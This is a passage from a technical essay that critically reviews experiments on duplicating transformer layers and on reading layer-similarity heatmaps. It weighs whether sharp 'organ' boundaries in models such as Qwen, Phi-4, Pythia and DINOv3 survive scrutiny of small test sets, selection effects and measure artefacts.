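The arithmetic column is more compatible with Ng's view, because layer 33 alone gives only about 64% of the largest gain. But the gain rises from one layer to three to five without a sudden jump, which is closer to gradual refinement than to a recipe that fails when a step is missing. Going from one layer to five also adds only 0.01.

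Another of Ng's results suggests that the repeated layers don't even have to be adjacent. He trained a statistical model on the variants he had already measured and used it to rank two million new ones. The top candidate he then tested repeated three separate layers, around positions 19, 43 and 51, and gained 0.0328 on arithmetic and 0.0824 on EQ. Contiguous blocks were still more efficient in the retest. But three scattered layers, none near layer 33, shouldn't bring such a gain if the benefit comes from a second pass through one complete unit.

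All of these results are for Qwen3.5-27B, so it could still be true that only whole blocks help in Qwen2-72B, the model from which Ng got the idea.

### Luck in thousands of cells

Choosing the best of several thousand cells produces a large gain even if duplication does nothing useful. If every cell's change in score were an independent random draw, the best of 3,240 would lie about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. In a made-up example where repeating a block randomly raises or lowers the score on each question by about 0.15, the average change over 16 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best cell then gains about 0.13, close to the 0.12 gained by the best arithmetic block in Qwen3.5-27B.

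The cells aren't independent, because neighbours such as (45, 52) and (45, 53) repeat nearly the same layers. This reduces the largest gain expected by chance. If the map had only as much independent variation as 100 separate cells, the best would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, for a gain of about 0.09 in the example. But it also means that cells that score high by chance tend to sit next to each other, and a group of them looks like a patch with borders.

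The changes in score across the maps depend systematically on which layers run twice. Ng trained the statistical model on 4,411 measured variants and tested it on 232 others. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured scores was 0.94 for EQ and 0.79 for arithmetic (1 would be a perfect ranking), which is too high for the differences between cells to be pure noise.

However, those variants all answered the same questions, because *RYS*, dnhkng's code for the scans, uses fixed question sets. A predictable pattern could therefore still be specific to 16 questions. Suppose the model drops a digit in one particular answer whenever the block extends past layer 40. The map would show a straight edge there, and the statistical model would learn to predict it, but the edge might disappear with a different question.

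The measured gain from repeating one layer can depend heavily on the choice of questions. On the 16 EQ scenarios, no single-layer repeat gained more than 0.0131. On the 139 scenarios, repeating layer 33 gained 0.0945, about seven times that maximum. The small test missed this improvement, which required only one extra layer, so its many blank cells are weak evidence that repeating a single layer does nothing.

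That jump may simply reflect a low score for the unmodified model. The four EQ gains in the retest differ by only 0.0064, although the number of repeated layers ranges from one to eight, and all four are measured against that same score. If it was low on the larger set, for instance because the model formatted some answers badly, every variant would appear to gain about the same amount. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by looking at repeats of layers far from layer 33. If most of those also gained about 0.09, the unmodified model's score would be the outlier.

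Gains also shrank in the retest, as one would expect after selecting the best results from a search. Block (24, 35) had a combined gain of 0.2104 in the search but didn't make the final four. Since it is larger than all of them, its combined gain on the new questions can't have been higher than the 0.1288 of (26, 34), or it would have been on the list. Luck probably isn't the only cause, because Ng also changed the mix of arithmetic questions. The first set was mostly cube roots, while half of the new one is square roots. *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF* reports the same problem in a later Qwen model, where repeating layers 16 to 19 raised the score on a small reasoning test by 11.76 percentage points but slightly lowered the score on the larger EQ set.

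With more than a hundred questions, luck shifts an average by a little over a third as much as it does with 16. Under the same made-up assumption as before, the best of 397 variants with no real benefit would still appear to gain about 0.04 on either test. The EQ gains of about 0.1 are well above that, so they are probably real unless the unmodified model's score is inaccurate. The arithmetic gains of 0.02 to 0.03 are below it, and I'd be reluctant to draw conclusions from the differences between them.

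Ng's larger tests and the leaderboard are good evidence that his winners weren't just lucky, but they don't test the boundaries. A boundary is visible only next to blocks that fail, and nearly all of the 397 variants were picked for their high scores. To check the boundaries, Ng would have to redraw the whole map with new questions and see whether they stay in the same place. For GLM-4.7, it would be enough to test the blocks in and around the arithmetic patch, perhaps a hundred of them, on questions that weren't used to find the patch.

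## Duplication experiments by other researchers

Most people who have duplicated layers since March 2026 took the idea from Ng's blog post, and some also used his questions, so their results are less independent than the number of models suggests. Still, their experiments extend the method to much smaller language models and to an image model.

### Whether a shift of one layer matters

On 18 March 2026, xlayn announced llm-circuit-finder in *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*. It is a hobby project with tools for finding blocks of layers worth duplicating in downloadable models. According to xlayn, the edges of these blocks are so sharp that shifting a block by one layer makes the effect of duplication disappear or reverse.

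The main result is for Devstral-24B, a programming model. Running layers 12 to 14 twice raised its score on logical deduction from 11 to 38 correct answers out of 50. On the other benchmarks, which also had 50 questions each, its score rose from 24 to 32 on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) and from 36 to 39 on short programming tasks.

Luck can't explain 27 extra correct answers out of 50, but the starting score is odd. The task is to work out the order of five objects, with five options to choose from, so guessing would get about ten right. A model that solves half of GSM8K should do better than that, unless it was writing its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. Duplication may then have repaired the format and not the reasoning. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related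 system, in which a small network chooses which blocks to skip or repeat for each question, gained only from repaired answer formats. When the prompt already fixed the format, the network's first choice was always the normal forward pass.

The final questions weren't entirely new either, because xlayn had chosen the block from about ten candidates using a short test whose reasoning questions came from the same benchmarks. After a later run of the full test suite, xlayn reported that the model did much better on GSM8K but "lost a bit on the other categories". xlayn gave no figures in that comment, so it isn't clear how much of the jump in logical deduction remained.

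A scan of Phi-4, a 40-layer model, is more useful for judging the edges because it includes blocks that differ by one layer at the end. The reasoning scores change in steps of 5.88 percentage points, which implies that the test had 17 questions.

| Block repeated | Change in maths | Change in EQ | Reasoning questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 16 |
| [6, 9) | +0.040 | +1.21 | 16 |
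| [6, 10) | +0.072 | +1.88 | 15 |
| [6, 11) | +0.076 | +1.13 | 17 |
| [6, 12) | +0.029 | +0.90 | 16 |

xlayn's combined score adds the changes in EQ and reasoning, both in points out of 100, and leaves out maths. It jumps from −4.01 to +7.02 when the end of the block moves from 10 to 11, but this apparent sharp edge comes from two reasoning questions. Maths and EQ improve for all four blocks. If [6, 11) were an organ, repeating only its first three layers, [6, 9), should do nothing for maths, but it gives about half of the largest gain. The drop at [6, 12) fits an organ's outer edge better, although on a test as short as Ng's it could come from a single question.

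Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, also claims that shifting a block by one layer in either direction removes the gain or does harm, citing published results and new experiments. But the new scans couldn't test this, because they moved the start of the block five layers at a time. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 17 reasoning questions correctly with layers [3, 6) repeated and 16 of them (94.1%) with [8, 11) repeated. Panuganti takes this one-question difference, between blocks that start five layers apart, as confirmation of precise boundaries.

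Even a real edge isn't necessarily the border of a functional unit. Under xlayn's post, the commenter taliesinb argued that several circuits of different lengths probably overlap in the same layers. Repeating a three-layer block might help because the block happens to contain all of one circuit, and the gain from repeating that circuit outweighs the damage from repeating part of another. Moving the block by one layer could then change the score sharply, even though the layers don't form an organ.

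### Predicting the best block

Panuganti estimates that a scan of a 40-layer model takes 15 to 30 GPU-hours, even when limited to blocks of three to five layers. CircuitProbe is a method for predicting the best blocks in under five minutes, without duplicating any layers.

It runs 10 to 50 short texts through the unmodified model and measures the length of each layer's update. In the first few layers this length can change 10- to 50-fold from one layer to the next, and then it settles down. Panuganti expects a good block where it settles, and gives each candidate the score

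```
stability = 1.5 × steadiness + growth + transition + 0.5 × rank
```

Steadiness is high if neighbouring layers in the block make updates of similar length. Growth is high if the differences between texts increase at a rate typical of the model. Transition is a bonus for blocks that follow layers with much larger updates, and rank reflects how many different directions the updates take. A second formula gives higher scores to blocks whose updates are unusually large and vary a lot between texts, so it picks out the last few layers. CircuitProbe rescales both scores and uses the higher one.

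In all nine models that Panuganti analysed, the method predicts one good block in the first quarter of the stack and another at the end. This agreement is weak evidence about reasoning, because the formulas would pick out the first stable stretch of layers and the last large updates in almost any transformer.

The predictions have had little testing. Phi-4 isn't an independent test, because Panuganti developed the stability score after an earlier formula, based only on unusual activations, had ranked xlayn's best block, [6, 11), 93rd out of 114. The stability score ranks it sixth. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper gives two different top predictions. The description of the scan gives [3, 6), which was the best of the ten blocks tested, but the list of predictions gives [6, 11), which shares no layers with [3, 6) and wasn't included in the scan. The paper also gives two top predictions for Mistral-7B,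 [2, 5) and [3, 6).

For Qwen3-8B, CircuitProbe predicts blocks [8, 11) and [33, 36), but when Westerhoff and colleagues repeated every possible block, layers 18 to 22 worked best. Their scan used a different benchmark, which may explain part of the mismatch. It also found a sharp boundary at layer 6, shortly before the first predicted block, so CircuitProbe may be detecting the end of an early stage rather than the layers where reasoning happens.

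The predicted start didn't change when Panuganti replaced English texts with Hindi, Chinese or French ones, or reasoning problems with general text. This makes the method convenient, but it doesn't support the idea of organs that serve particular types of data, because a structure that looks the same for every input is more likely to be a processing stage.

Panuganti also tested duplication on 250 questions, 100 from GSM8K and 150 from three other reasoning tasks:

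| Model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 106 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 41 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 150 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 123 | 135 |
| Mistral-7B | 132 | 118 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 126 | 122 |

Panuganti concludes that duplication consistently helps models with up to about 3 billion weights, but Qwen2.5-1.5B answered just one more question correctly. TinyLlama gained much more, but the method had ranked its best block only fourth, so Panuganti must have tested several blocks. Picking the best one would inflate the gain if the same questions were used both to choose the block and to measure the gain.

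The Mistral result suggests that small tests can mislead. On the 17 reasoning questions, repeating [2, 5) raised the number of correct answers from 5 to 12, the largest gain among the twelve blocks tested. Repeating [2, 7) lowered it to 4, as Ng would predict for a block that runs past the end of an organ. On the 250 questions, duplication made the model worse. Panuganti suggests that duplication strengthens specific reasoning skills and disrupts broader ones, but the larger benchmark also consists of reasoning tasks. Repeating another block, [17, 20), added five correct answers on the small test. If two distant blocks both help that much, the unmodified model may have done unusually badly on those questions.

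### Scans of every block in small Qwen models

Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%* describes a complete scan of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and therefore 666 possible blocks, plus the unmodified model. It took nine hours on one gaming graphics card. The blogger used Ng's 16 arithmetic questions and 16 EQ scenarios and didn't retest the winners on fresh ones. The combined score, out of a possible 2, rose as follows:

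| Layers repeated | Extra layers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.054 |
| 21 | 1 | 1.179 |
| 21 and 22 | 2 | 1.192 |
| 14 to 35 | 22 | 1.202 |

Repeating layer 21 alone gives about 85% of the largest gain, which conflicts with dnhkng's claim on Hacker News that duplicating a single layer does nothing. The blogger notes that 14 of 35 single-layer repeats beat the unmodified model and suggests that layers in small models are less specialised. That count isn't impressive in itself, since about half the repeats would beat the unmodified model if repeating a layer changed scores at random. Model size may not explain the difference from Ng's first results, because a single layer also gave most of the EQ gain in his 27-billion-weight model once he used more questions.

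The map has an abrupt edge near the start of the stack, only one or two layers wide. Duplicating a long block that begins before about layer 5 makes the model produce garbage. The program may have exaggerated this edge, because it stopped testing a block early if the first two arithmetic answers were both garbage. However, Westerhoff and colleagues found an edge in almost the same place, at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, which also has 36 layers. They tested on part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and accuracy collapsed for blocks that combined layers from before and after layer 6. The two scans used unrelated questions, so their agreement is good evidence that the edge is real, at least in the Qwen3 family.

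Both scans place this boundary where early processing would give way to the middle of the stack, and it appears for arithmetic as well as for a broad mix of subjects, so it probably isn't the edge of an organ. The evidence on the late layers is less clear. Austin's Nerdy Things calls layers 30 and above "decoding territory" and reports that repeating them produces garbage, but the best block in the table includes all of them.

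The Qwen3-4B maps are the best evidence in these studies that where duplication helps depends on the task. The EQ gains cluster around layers 7 to 16, while the arithmetic gains extend from the middle to the upper layers. In layers 21 to 27, arithmetic improves a lot and EQ hardly changes. In layers 7 to 15, EQ improves a lot, but arithmetic also improves moderately, so this isn't a double dissociation. The model also started at 0.305 on arithmetic and 0.749 on EQ, which left far more room for arithmetic to improve.

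A larger test on Qwen3-8B found little benefit from duplication. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) chose a block of nine layers to repeat by how well the modified model predicted held-out reasoning text, without using any benchmark. Many repeats seem to improve a model's predictions only because they make it less confident, so the researchers corrected each candidate for overconfidence before comparing them. Repeating the chosen block raised accuracy on GSM8K from 89.4% to 91.4%, and on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500 from 76.0% to 76.6%. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.74).

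*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) covers more models, from seven families, in 45 combinations of model and benchmark. Sukthanker and Cameron cite its finding that the best blocks lie 45% to 60% of the way through the stack. Layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B fit that range, as does layer 21 of Qwen3-4B. For mixture-of-experts models, *Training-Free Looped Transformers* recommends repeating each layer several times before moving on to the next, as the safer default. This should be the wrong way to repeat a block if its layers work only as a complete sequence. Similarly, xlayn reports that running each of Devstral's layers 13, 14 and 15 twice before moving on to the next produced what xlayn calls a "pure math specialist".

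### Gains from repeating the first layers

In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, published before Ng's blog post, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) found gains from repeating early layers, where Ng's maps show harm. They used four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. They repeated one layer at a time, adding 1 to 16 copies, and tested the models on ten BIG-bench tasks with 39 to 1,500 questions each. One extra copy of a layer from the first tenth of the stack improved scores by an average of 8.8% relative to the original model. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers usually lowered scores.

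The average includes all the early layers, so it doesn't depend on choosing the best one. Repeating the first layer also helped in some larger models, improving scores by 8.4% in Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% in LLaMA 3.1 8B. As with Ng's gain on MuSR, though, low starting scores can inflate these percentages. In Pythia 160M, one extra copy of the first layer raised the score for finding the odd word in a list from 0.25 to 0.34, or about eight more correct answers out of 86. Elsewhere, the paper reports an improvement of only 7% for the same change to the same model.

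They describe the method as duplicating multi-head self-attention layers. If that means only the attention part of a layer, it differs from Ng's method like this:

```
normal layer:              attention → feed-forward
attention duplicated:      attention → attention → feed-forward
whole layer duplicated:    attention → feed-forward → attention → feed-forward
```

Repeating only attention lets each token collect information from earlier tokens again, but the feed-forward network still runs once. If the first feed-forward networks do much of the conversion of tokens into internal form, this would avoid the second conversion that Ng considers harmful. However, they describe replacing "layer i" with several copies, and they estimate that one copy increases the running time by up to 1/N in a model with N layers. Both details suggest that they may have copied whole layers.

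Even then, the results could differ from Ng's. Eyal and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to fixed answer options, while Ng's models had to write long numbers correctly. The length of the repeated block also matters. When a single early layer is repeated, it receives its own output on the second pass, which is usually close to its normal input. When the same layer starts a long repeated block, it receives a hidden state from the middle of the stack instead. This would explain why repeating layer 2 or 5 alone helped in Qwen3-4B, while long blocks starting there or earlier often failed.

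They also found that the benefit of repeating the first layers depended more on the task than on the size of the model. This is a problem for Ng's argument from task-specific maps. Every input passes through the first layer, so that layer can't be an organ for a particular task, yet repeating it helps some tasks much more than others. Differences between tasks in a duplication map could therefore arise without task-specific organs.

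### Different blocks for different species

*Inference-Path Optimization via Circuit Duplication in Frozen Visual Transformers* (Rost, 2026) reports the most direct search for specialised blocks. Rost used DINOv3, a 12-layer model that turns images into vectors, and left its weights unchanged. He repeated each of the 66 blocks of two or more consecutive layers, then used simple classifiers to sort the resulting vectors into 20 categories of sea life, such as octopus, eel and coral. He set aside 40% of the training images for choosing blocks and kept a separate test set for the final scores.

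With all the remaining labels available, the unmodified model had an average F1 score of 0.832. F1 combines the share of animals of a kind that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. The average was 0.855 with one block for all categories and 0.875 when each category had its own. About 15 of the 20 categories did best with their own block, and Rost concludes that different species benefit from different paths through the model.

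The count of 15 is weak evidence because, if many blocks performed about equally well, small random differences would give nearly every species a different best block. The improvement in score on new images matters more, but part of it comes from Rost also letting each species use its own best classifier. The unmodified model scores 0.847 when given the same choice of classifiers, which reduces the gain from 4.3 points to 2.8.

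The species' own blocks also never scored below the unmodified model or the shared block in any of the 20 categories. This is surprising because the blocks were chosen using other images, and we would expect a few choices to lower the score, especially with only ten octopuses in the test set. The pattern would be easier to explain if the test images had influenced the selection, although Rost describes a procedure that should have prevented this. He also doesn't report where the preferred blocks are, so we can't tell whether those for similar species are in neighbouring layers.

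### Where the best blocks were

| Study | Model | Best block | Start, as share of depth | Layers | Was one layer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyal and colleagues | Pythia | one of the first layers | 0–10% | 1 | yes, but they tried only single layers |
| Panuganti | Mistral-7B | [2, 5) | 6% | 3 | not tested |
| Panuganti | Qwen2.5-7B | [3, 6) | 11% | 3 | not tested |
| xlayn | Phi-4 | [6, 11) | 15% | 5 | not tested |
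| xlayn | Devstral-24B | [12, 15) | 30% | 3 | not reported |
| Austin's Nerdy Things | Qwen3-4B | [14, 36) | 39% | 22 | nearly, 85% of the gain |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | layers 18 to 22 | 50% | 4 or 5 | weaker than the block |
| Rost | DINOv3 | differs by species | not reported | 2 or more | not tested |

Ng's first two premises, that duplication maps have sharp edges and that these edges aren't noise, are well supported for one edge, the early boundary in the Qwen3 models. Nobody has shown the same for the narrow edges around a block of three to five layers, where scores often differ by only one or two questions. Westerhoff and colleagues found that when a combination of skipped and repeated layers corrects a wrong answer, undoing one of the changes usually brings the error back. Individual answers can therefore flip between neighboring cells of a map, and with only 17 questions,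 such flips are enough to produce an edge.

The evidence is mostly against the premise that only whole blocks help. The studies that seem to support it either never tried single layers or relied on very small tests, and duplicating single layers brought clear gains in Qwen3-4B and Pythia. Results from Qwen3-4B, and perhaps DINOv3, give some support to the premise that block edges differ between tasks. A convincing test would duplicate the separate arithmetic and EQ regions of Qwen3-4B and check on new questions whether each still helps its own task more than the other.

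## What a boundary in a similarity heatmap means

Ng needed thousands of altered models to draw his maps. A similarity heatmap needs only the hidden states from ordinary runs of the unmodified model, and it also often contains bright squares with sharp borders. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a layer less similar to earlier ones may mark the border of a component, while similar layers probably belong to the same one.

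A similarity heatmap records only a correlation between hidden states, while a duplication map records the effect of a change to the model. So although looking for organs with a heatmap would take very little compute, the heatmap can't show on its own what the model would gain if a layer ran twice, or lose if the layer were missing.

### Cosine similarity and CKA

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. For one token's hidden states x_i and x_j it is

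```
cos(x_i, x_j) = (x_i · x_j) / (|x_i| |x_j|)
```

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results, and |x| is the length of x. The score is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A heatmap cell usually contains the average over many tokens.

Linear CKA compares how two layers arrange a set of inputs. First, subtract from every hidden state at a layer the average of all hidden states at that layer. Then make a table K_i containing the dot product of every pair of inputs at layer i, and a table K_j for layer j. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

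```
CKA(i, j) = (K_i · K_j) / (|K_i| |K_j|)
```

The two scores ignore different things:

| What happens between the two layers | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| every hidden state doubles in length | 1 | 1 |
| every hidden state turns by 90 degrees in one common rotation | 0 | 1 |
| every hidden state receives the same large extra vector | usually falls | 1 |
| the inputs swap places with one another | usually falls | usually falls |

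A common rotation preserves all the information, but it would badly disrupt the next layer's computation, because that layer reads particular directions in the residual stream. CKA is therefore the better score for comparing two different models, whose coordinates are unrelated. Cosine similarity is more relevant when reconnecting the layers of a single model.

### What an edge measures

In *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*, Nicolini derives exactly how the cosine depends on what the layers add. Let x be the hidden state before a block and S the sum of all the block's updates, so the hidden state after the block is x + S. Let r be the length of S divided by the length of x, and p the angle between them. Then x · S = |x|² r cos p, and the rest follows:

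```
x · (x + S)   = |x|² (1 + r cos p)
|x + S|       = |x| √(1 + r² + 2r cos p)

cosine        = (1 + r cos p) / √(1 + r² + 2r cos p)
```

Some values:

| Relative size r | p = 0° | p = 90° | p = 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.316 | −0.189 |

An update in the direction of the stream vector x leaves the cosine at 1, however large the update is. Small updates in other directions barely lower it. If r is the length of the update divided by the length of x, and p is the angle between them, the cosine is about 1 − ½ r² sin² p for small r. An update a tenth as long as x therefore lowers the cosine by at most about 0.005. This makes a run of middle layers look more uniform than it is.

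Only the size and direction of the update appear in the formula. An edge means that a layer made a large update that turned the hidden state, and the update could have been for anything. Nor do the layers on either side of the edge have to work together. Take five layers whose updates are all at right angles to each other and to the original hidden state, which has length 10. Layer 2 adds a vector of length 10, and the others add vectors of length 1. The cosines between the six hidden states are:

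```
        x_0    x_1    x_2    x_3    x_4    x_5
x_0    1.00   1.00   0.99   0.70   0.70   0.70
x_1    1.00   1.00   1.00   0.71   0.71   0.70
x_2    0.99   1.00   1.00   0.71   0.71   0.71
x_3    0.70   0.71   0.71   1.00   1.00   1.00
x_4    0.70   0.71   0.71   1.00   1.00   1.00
x_5    0.70   0.70   0.71   1.00   1.00   1.00
```

One large update is enough to produce the boundary between the two clean squares in this heatmap. Layers 0 and 1 have nothing in common except small updates, and the same is true of layers 3 and 4.

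An organ could also exist without producing a boundary in the heatmap. A block that computes a cube root might add the answer to the residual stream as a small update, so the cosine similarity between the block's input and output would stay close to 1.

### What centering removes

Hidden states at the same layer can have a lot in common regardless of the input. Nicolini warns that this shared component, which mostly reflects the layer's depth, can dominate the raw cosine similarity. He recommends centering the states by subtracting each layer's average, which CKA already does.

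Centering can make two layers look much less similar. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a vector of length 10, shared by all inputs and both layers, and a vector of length 1 that depends on the input. If the input-dependent vectors at the two layers are unrelated, the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, before centering and 0 after it.

Centering can also remove a boundary. If a layer adds the same vector of length 10, at right angles, to hidden states of length 10, the raw cosine across that layer is 0.71, and a raw cosine heatmap would have a sharp boundary there. The centered cosine is 1, because the layer hasn't changed how the inputs differ from each other. So it's worth checking whether a boundary remains after centering before interpreting it.

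### The evidence that borders separate components

Gao and colleagues used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance as their main measure, rather than cosine similarity or CKA. To compare two layers, they computed the distances between all pairs of inputs within each layer, then looked for the matching of points that made the two sets of distances agree best. The remaining disagreement is the distance between the layers. The matching doesn't have to pair each input with itself, so two layers can count as identical even if all the inputs have swapped places. This seems like a serious drawback in a measure of what layers do.

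They first tried it on a toy transformer with three layers, trained one after the other so that each did a known step of a calculation. The first layer added two numbers, a and b, and took the remainder after division by 59. The second added b to that result and took the remainder after division by 31, and the third did the same with 17. They then compared the correct result of each step with the values at 93 points inside the network, 31 per layer. The first result was closest to the output of the first layer, and the second to the output of the second layer. For the final result, nine points were about equally close.

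This shows that the distance can locate a known quantity. The heatmap of all 93 points is less convincing, because it compares the points with each other and not with known results. Gao and colleagues saw three main groups of points and noted that the number matched the three sums. But the true borders are after points 31 and 62, and the groups don't end there. One group, made up of roughly points 20 to 44 and 52 to 72, crosses both borders. The groups also recur about once per layer, so they probably reflect the kinds of quantity that every transformer layer computes, such as attention scores, and not how the layers divide the work.

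The second test used BERT, an older language model with twelve layers. The pre-trained model showed no major borders. After fine-tuning on Yelp reviews, which it had to classify as positive or negative, the last four layers stood apart from the first eight. This border was in much the same place for three different random seeds, so it isn't an accident of one training run. To check whether it mattered, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned only some of the layers and left the rest as they were:

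| Layers fine-tuned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| all twelve | 97.87% |
| last five | 97.47% |
| last four | 97.43% |
| last three | 97.19% |
| last two | 96.70% |
| only the last | 93.11% |

They take the drop from four layers to three as support for the border, because it is about six times as large as the drop from five to four. But the drop from three to two is twice as large again, and the drop from two to one is larger still. Accuracy falls faster and faster as fewer layers can adapt, with no break at the border. In another test, they kept only the first four layers of the pre-trained BERT, which removed every layer beyond the border. The shortened model still reached 97.86% accuracy, so judging reviews doesn't depend on having the last four layers.

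Pre-trained BERT had no visible borders in its heatmap, and they appeared only when the model learned a single task. Ng thinks that pre-training creates organs, so either BERT had none or the method couldn't detect them.

The blocks in a heatmap depend heavily on the similarity measure. On the fine-tuned BERT, CKA produced blocks similar to those of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, while most of the other measures showed no clear blocks. Gao and colleagues treat the clarity of the blocks as evidence for their measure, but that assumes the blocks are really there. The choice of measure also mattered when layers were removed from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *StructLens* (2026) removed about a tenth of the layers, starting with those that seemed to change the representation least, and the remaining model was better when the similarity measure took account of structure than when it was plain cosine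 similarity or CKA.

### Blocks that come from a few inputs

Some squares in CKA heatmaps depend on a few inputs. In 2020, Google Research found that large squares appear in heatmaps of image-recognition networks when the network becomes wider or deeper relative to the size of its training set. The layers inside a square share a dominant first principal component, the direction along which the inputs differ the most. This component was different in every trained network, although the networks shared other learned features.

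Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced that component to its source. They start by writing CKA in terms of principal components:

```
CKA = Σ_a Σ_b λ_a μ_b (u_a · v_b)² / ( √(Σ_a λ_a²) √(Σ_b μ_b²) )
```

Here λ_a is the variance that component a explains at the first layer, and u_a lists the inputs' positions along that component, rescaled to length 1. μ_b and v_b are the same quantities for component b at the second layer. Because the formula multiplies the variances, large components affect CKA out of proportion to the variance they explain. Suppose both layers have the same first component, which explains half of the variance, and the other half is split equally among fifty components that are completely unrelated between the layers. CKA is then 0.25/0.255, or about 0.98.

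In networks whose heatmaps had squares, the team found that most images had small values on the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. Within each network, these few images looked alike. They all had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network, and white backgrounds in a network with the same architecture but a different random start. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did.

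When Nguyen and colleagues left the most extreme 10% of images out of the comparison, the squares disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. The layers were still doing exactly what they had done before, so the borders can't have been a fixed feature of how the network divides its work. The researchers also trained networks without the squares by penalizing the dominant component, and these networks worked just as well on new images.

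These were mostly convolutional networks for small images, and the result may not carry over to language models. But language models can have a comparable imbalance, known as massive activations, in which a few coordinates of the hidden state, often at the first token of a text, are far larger than the rest. If a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, one of them 1,000 and the others about 1, then two layers that agree only on the large coordinate and are otherwise unrelated still have a cosine similarity of about 0.996. If such a value appears in an early layer and vanishes shortly before the last one, a raw cosine heatmap would contain a large bright square covering the middle of the stack.

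Centering would remove this square if every hidden state in the sample had the same large value. It wouldn't help if only the first token of each text had it and the heatmap included all tokens, because the first tokens would then act like the blue images. As with the image networks, the remedy is to leave out those tokens and redraw the heatmap. Patchnull gave no such details when he remarked that middle layers were similar, so we can't tell how much of the similarity he saw would remain after these corrections.

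### Swapping layers within and between blocks

Some borders do coincide with a change in function. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) also caution that similar representations needn't come from similar computations, and they test whether they do in vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. The cosine heatmaps of all their models contained a few bright squares along the diagonal. The researchers wrote an algorithm that places borders to make layers similar within blocks and different between them.

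They then replaced each block with a single layer that runs several times, and trained it to reproduce every hidden state of the original model. For DINOv2, a widely used vision model, two such layers recovered 96% of its accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, and three recovered 98%. In a smaller experiment, boundaries chosen by similarity usually gave better results than random ones, often by more than one standard deviation.

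In the most relevant experiment, Jacobs and colleagues replaced layers in the original DINOv2. The model stayed accurate when the replacement came from the same block, but its accuracy collapsed when the replacement came from a different block. A poor fit between the newly connected layers could explain part of the collapse. Even so, the boundaries in these heatmaps predict which replacements preserve accuracy.

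But these blocks are better described as stages, each repeating one kind of operation, than as organs in Ng's sense. Ng compared the layers of an organ to the steps of a recipe, so replacing one step with another should ruin the result. Layers that can replace each other are probably all doing much the same thing, which is closer to gradual refinement. Every image also passes through every block, and the study didn't test whether any block serves particular kinds of image.

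The training method also affects the blocks. Jacobs and colleagues trained some small models with stochastic depth, which leaves out random layers during training. Up to a point, the more often they left layers out, the more alike the layers became and the more easily a few repeated layers could imitate the model. A follow-up, *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026), trains a single step to do the work of each whole block. It groups neighbouring layers as long as the cosine distance across the group stays below a threshold set by the researchers. A stricter threshold produces more blocks, so the number of borders in this method depends partly on that setting.

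### Similar depths in different models

Ng responded to the suggestion that his patterns were a quirk of Qwen by saying that models from all the big labs have them. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides independent evidence that models from different labs develop in similar ways. Wolfram and Schein compared 24 downloadable language models with 1 to 70 billion weights, from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII.

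They gave each model the same 2,048 texts from the web and recorded the hidden state of the last token after every layer. For each text, they found the ten others with the most similar hidden states at that layer. The similarity of two layers is the average fraction of these ten neighbours that both layers share. This measure works across models of any width, and a few extreme inputs can't dominate it because every text counts equally.

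In one of their examples, an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of the article's ten nearest neighbours. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 on average. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model share six, yet layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model share none. In general, the layers of two models match best at proportionally similar depths, which appears as a bright diagonal when the layers of one are plotted against those of the other. This pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

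Texts can be neighbours for rather superficial reasons. Many of the neighbours found at the two earlier layers end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein don't claim to know why the models agree. All of the models were trained on large amounts of similar text, which may explain most of the agreement.

The finding also qualifies patchnull's observation. Two middle layers can have a very high CKA even when a text's nearest neighbours differ between them, because CKA mostly reflects the largest differences between inputs, while nearest neighbours often depend on small ones. The middle of the stack may therefore look static under CKA while nearest neighbours keep changing from layer to layer.

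The result gives Ng limited support. It makes it less likely that the pattern is purely a quirk of one lab's training, although none of the 24 models came from the Qwen or GLM families that he scanned. The models share a sequence of representations, but a sequence can change steadily without containing any components. General web text also couldn't reveal a block that is active only for arithmetic. If hidden states halfway through the stack are alike in most models, repeating the layers there should have similar effects in most models, whether or not any of them contains an organ.

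## The explanation from copied or repeated weights

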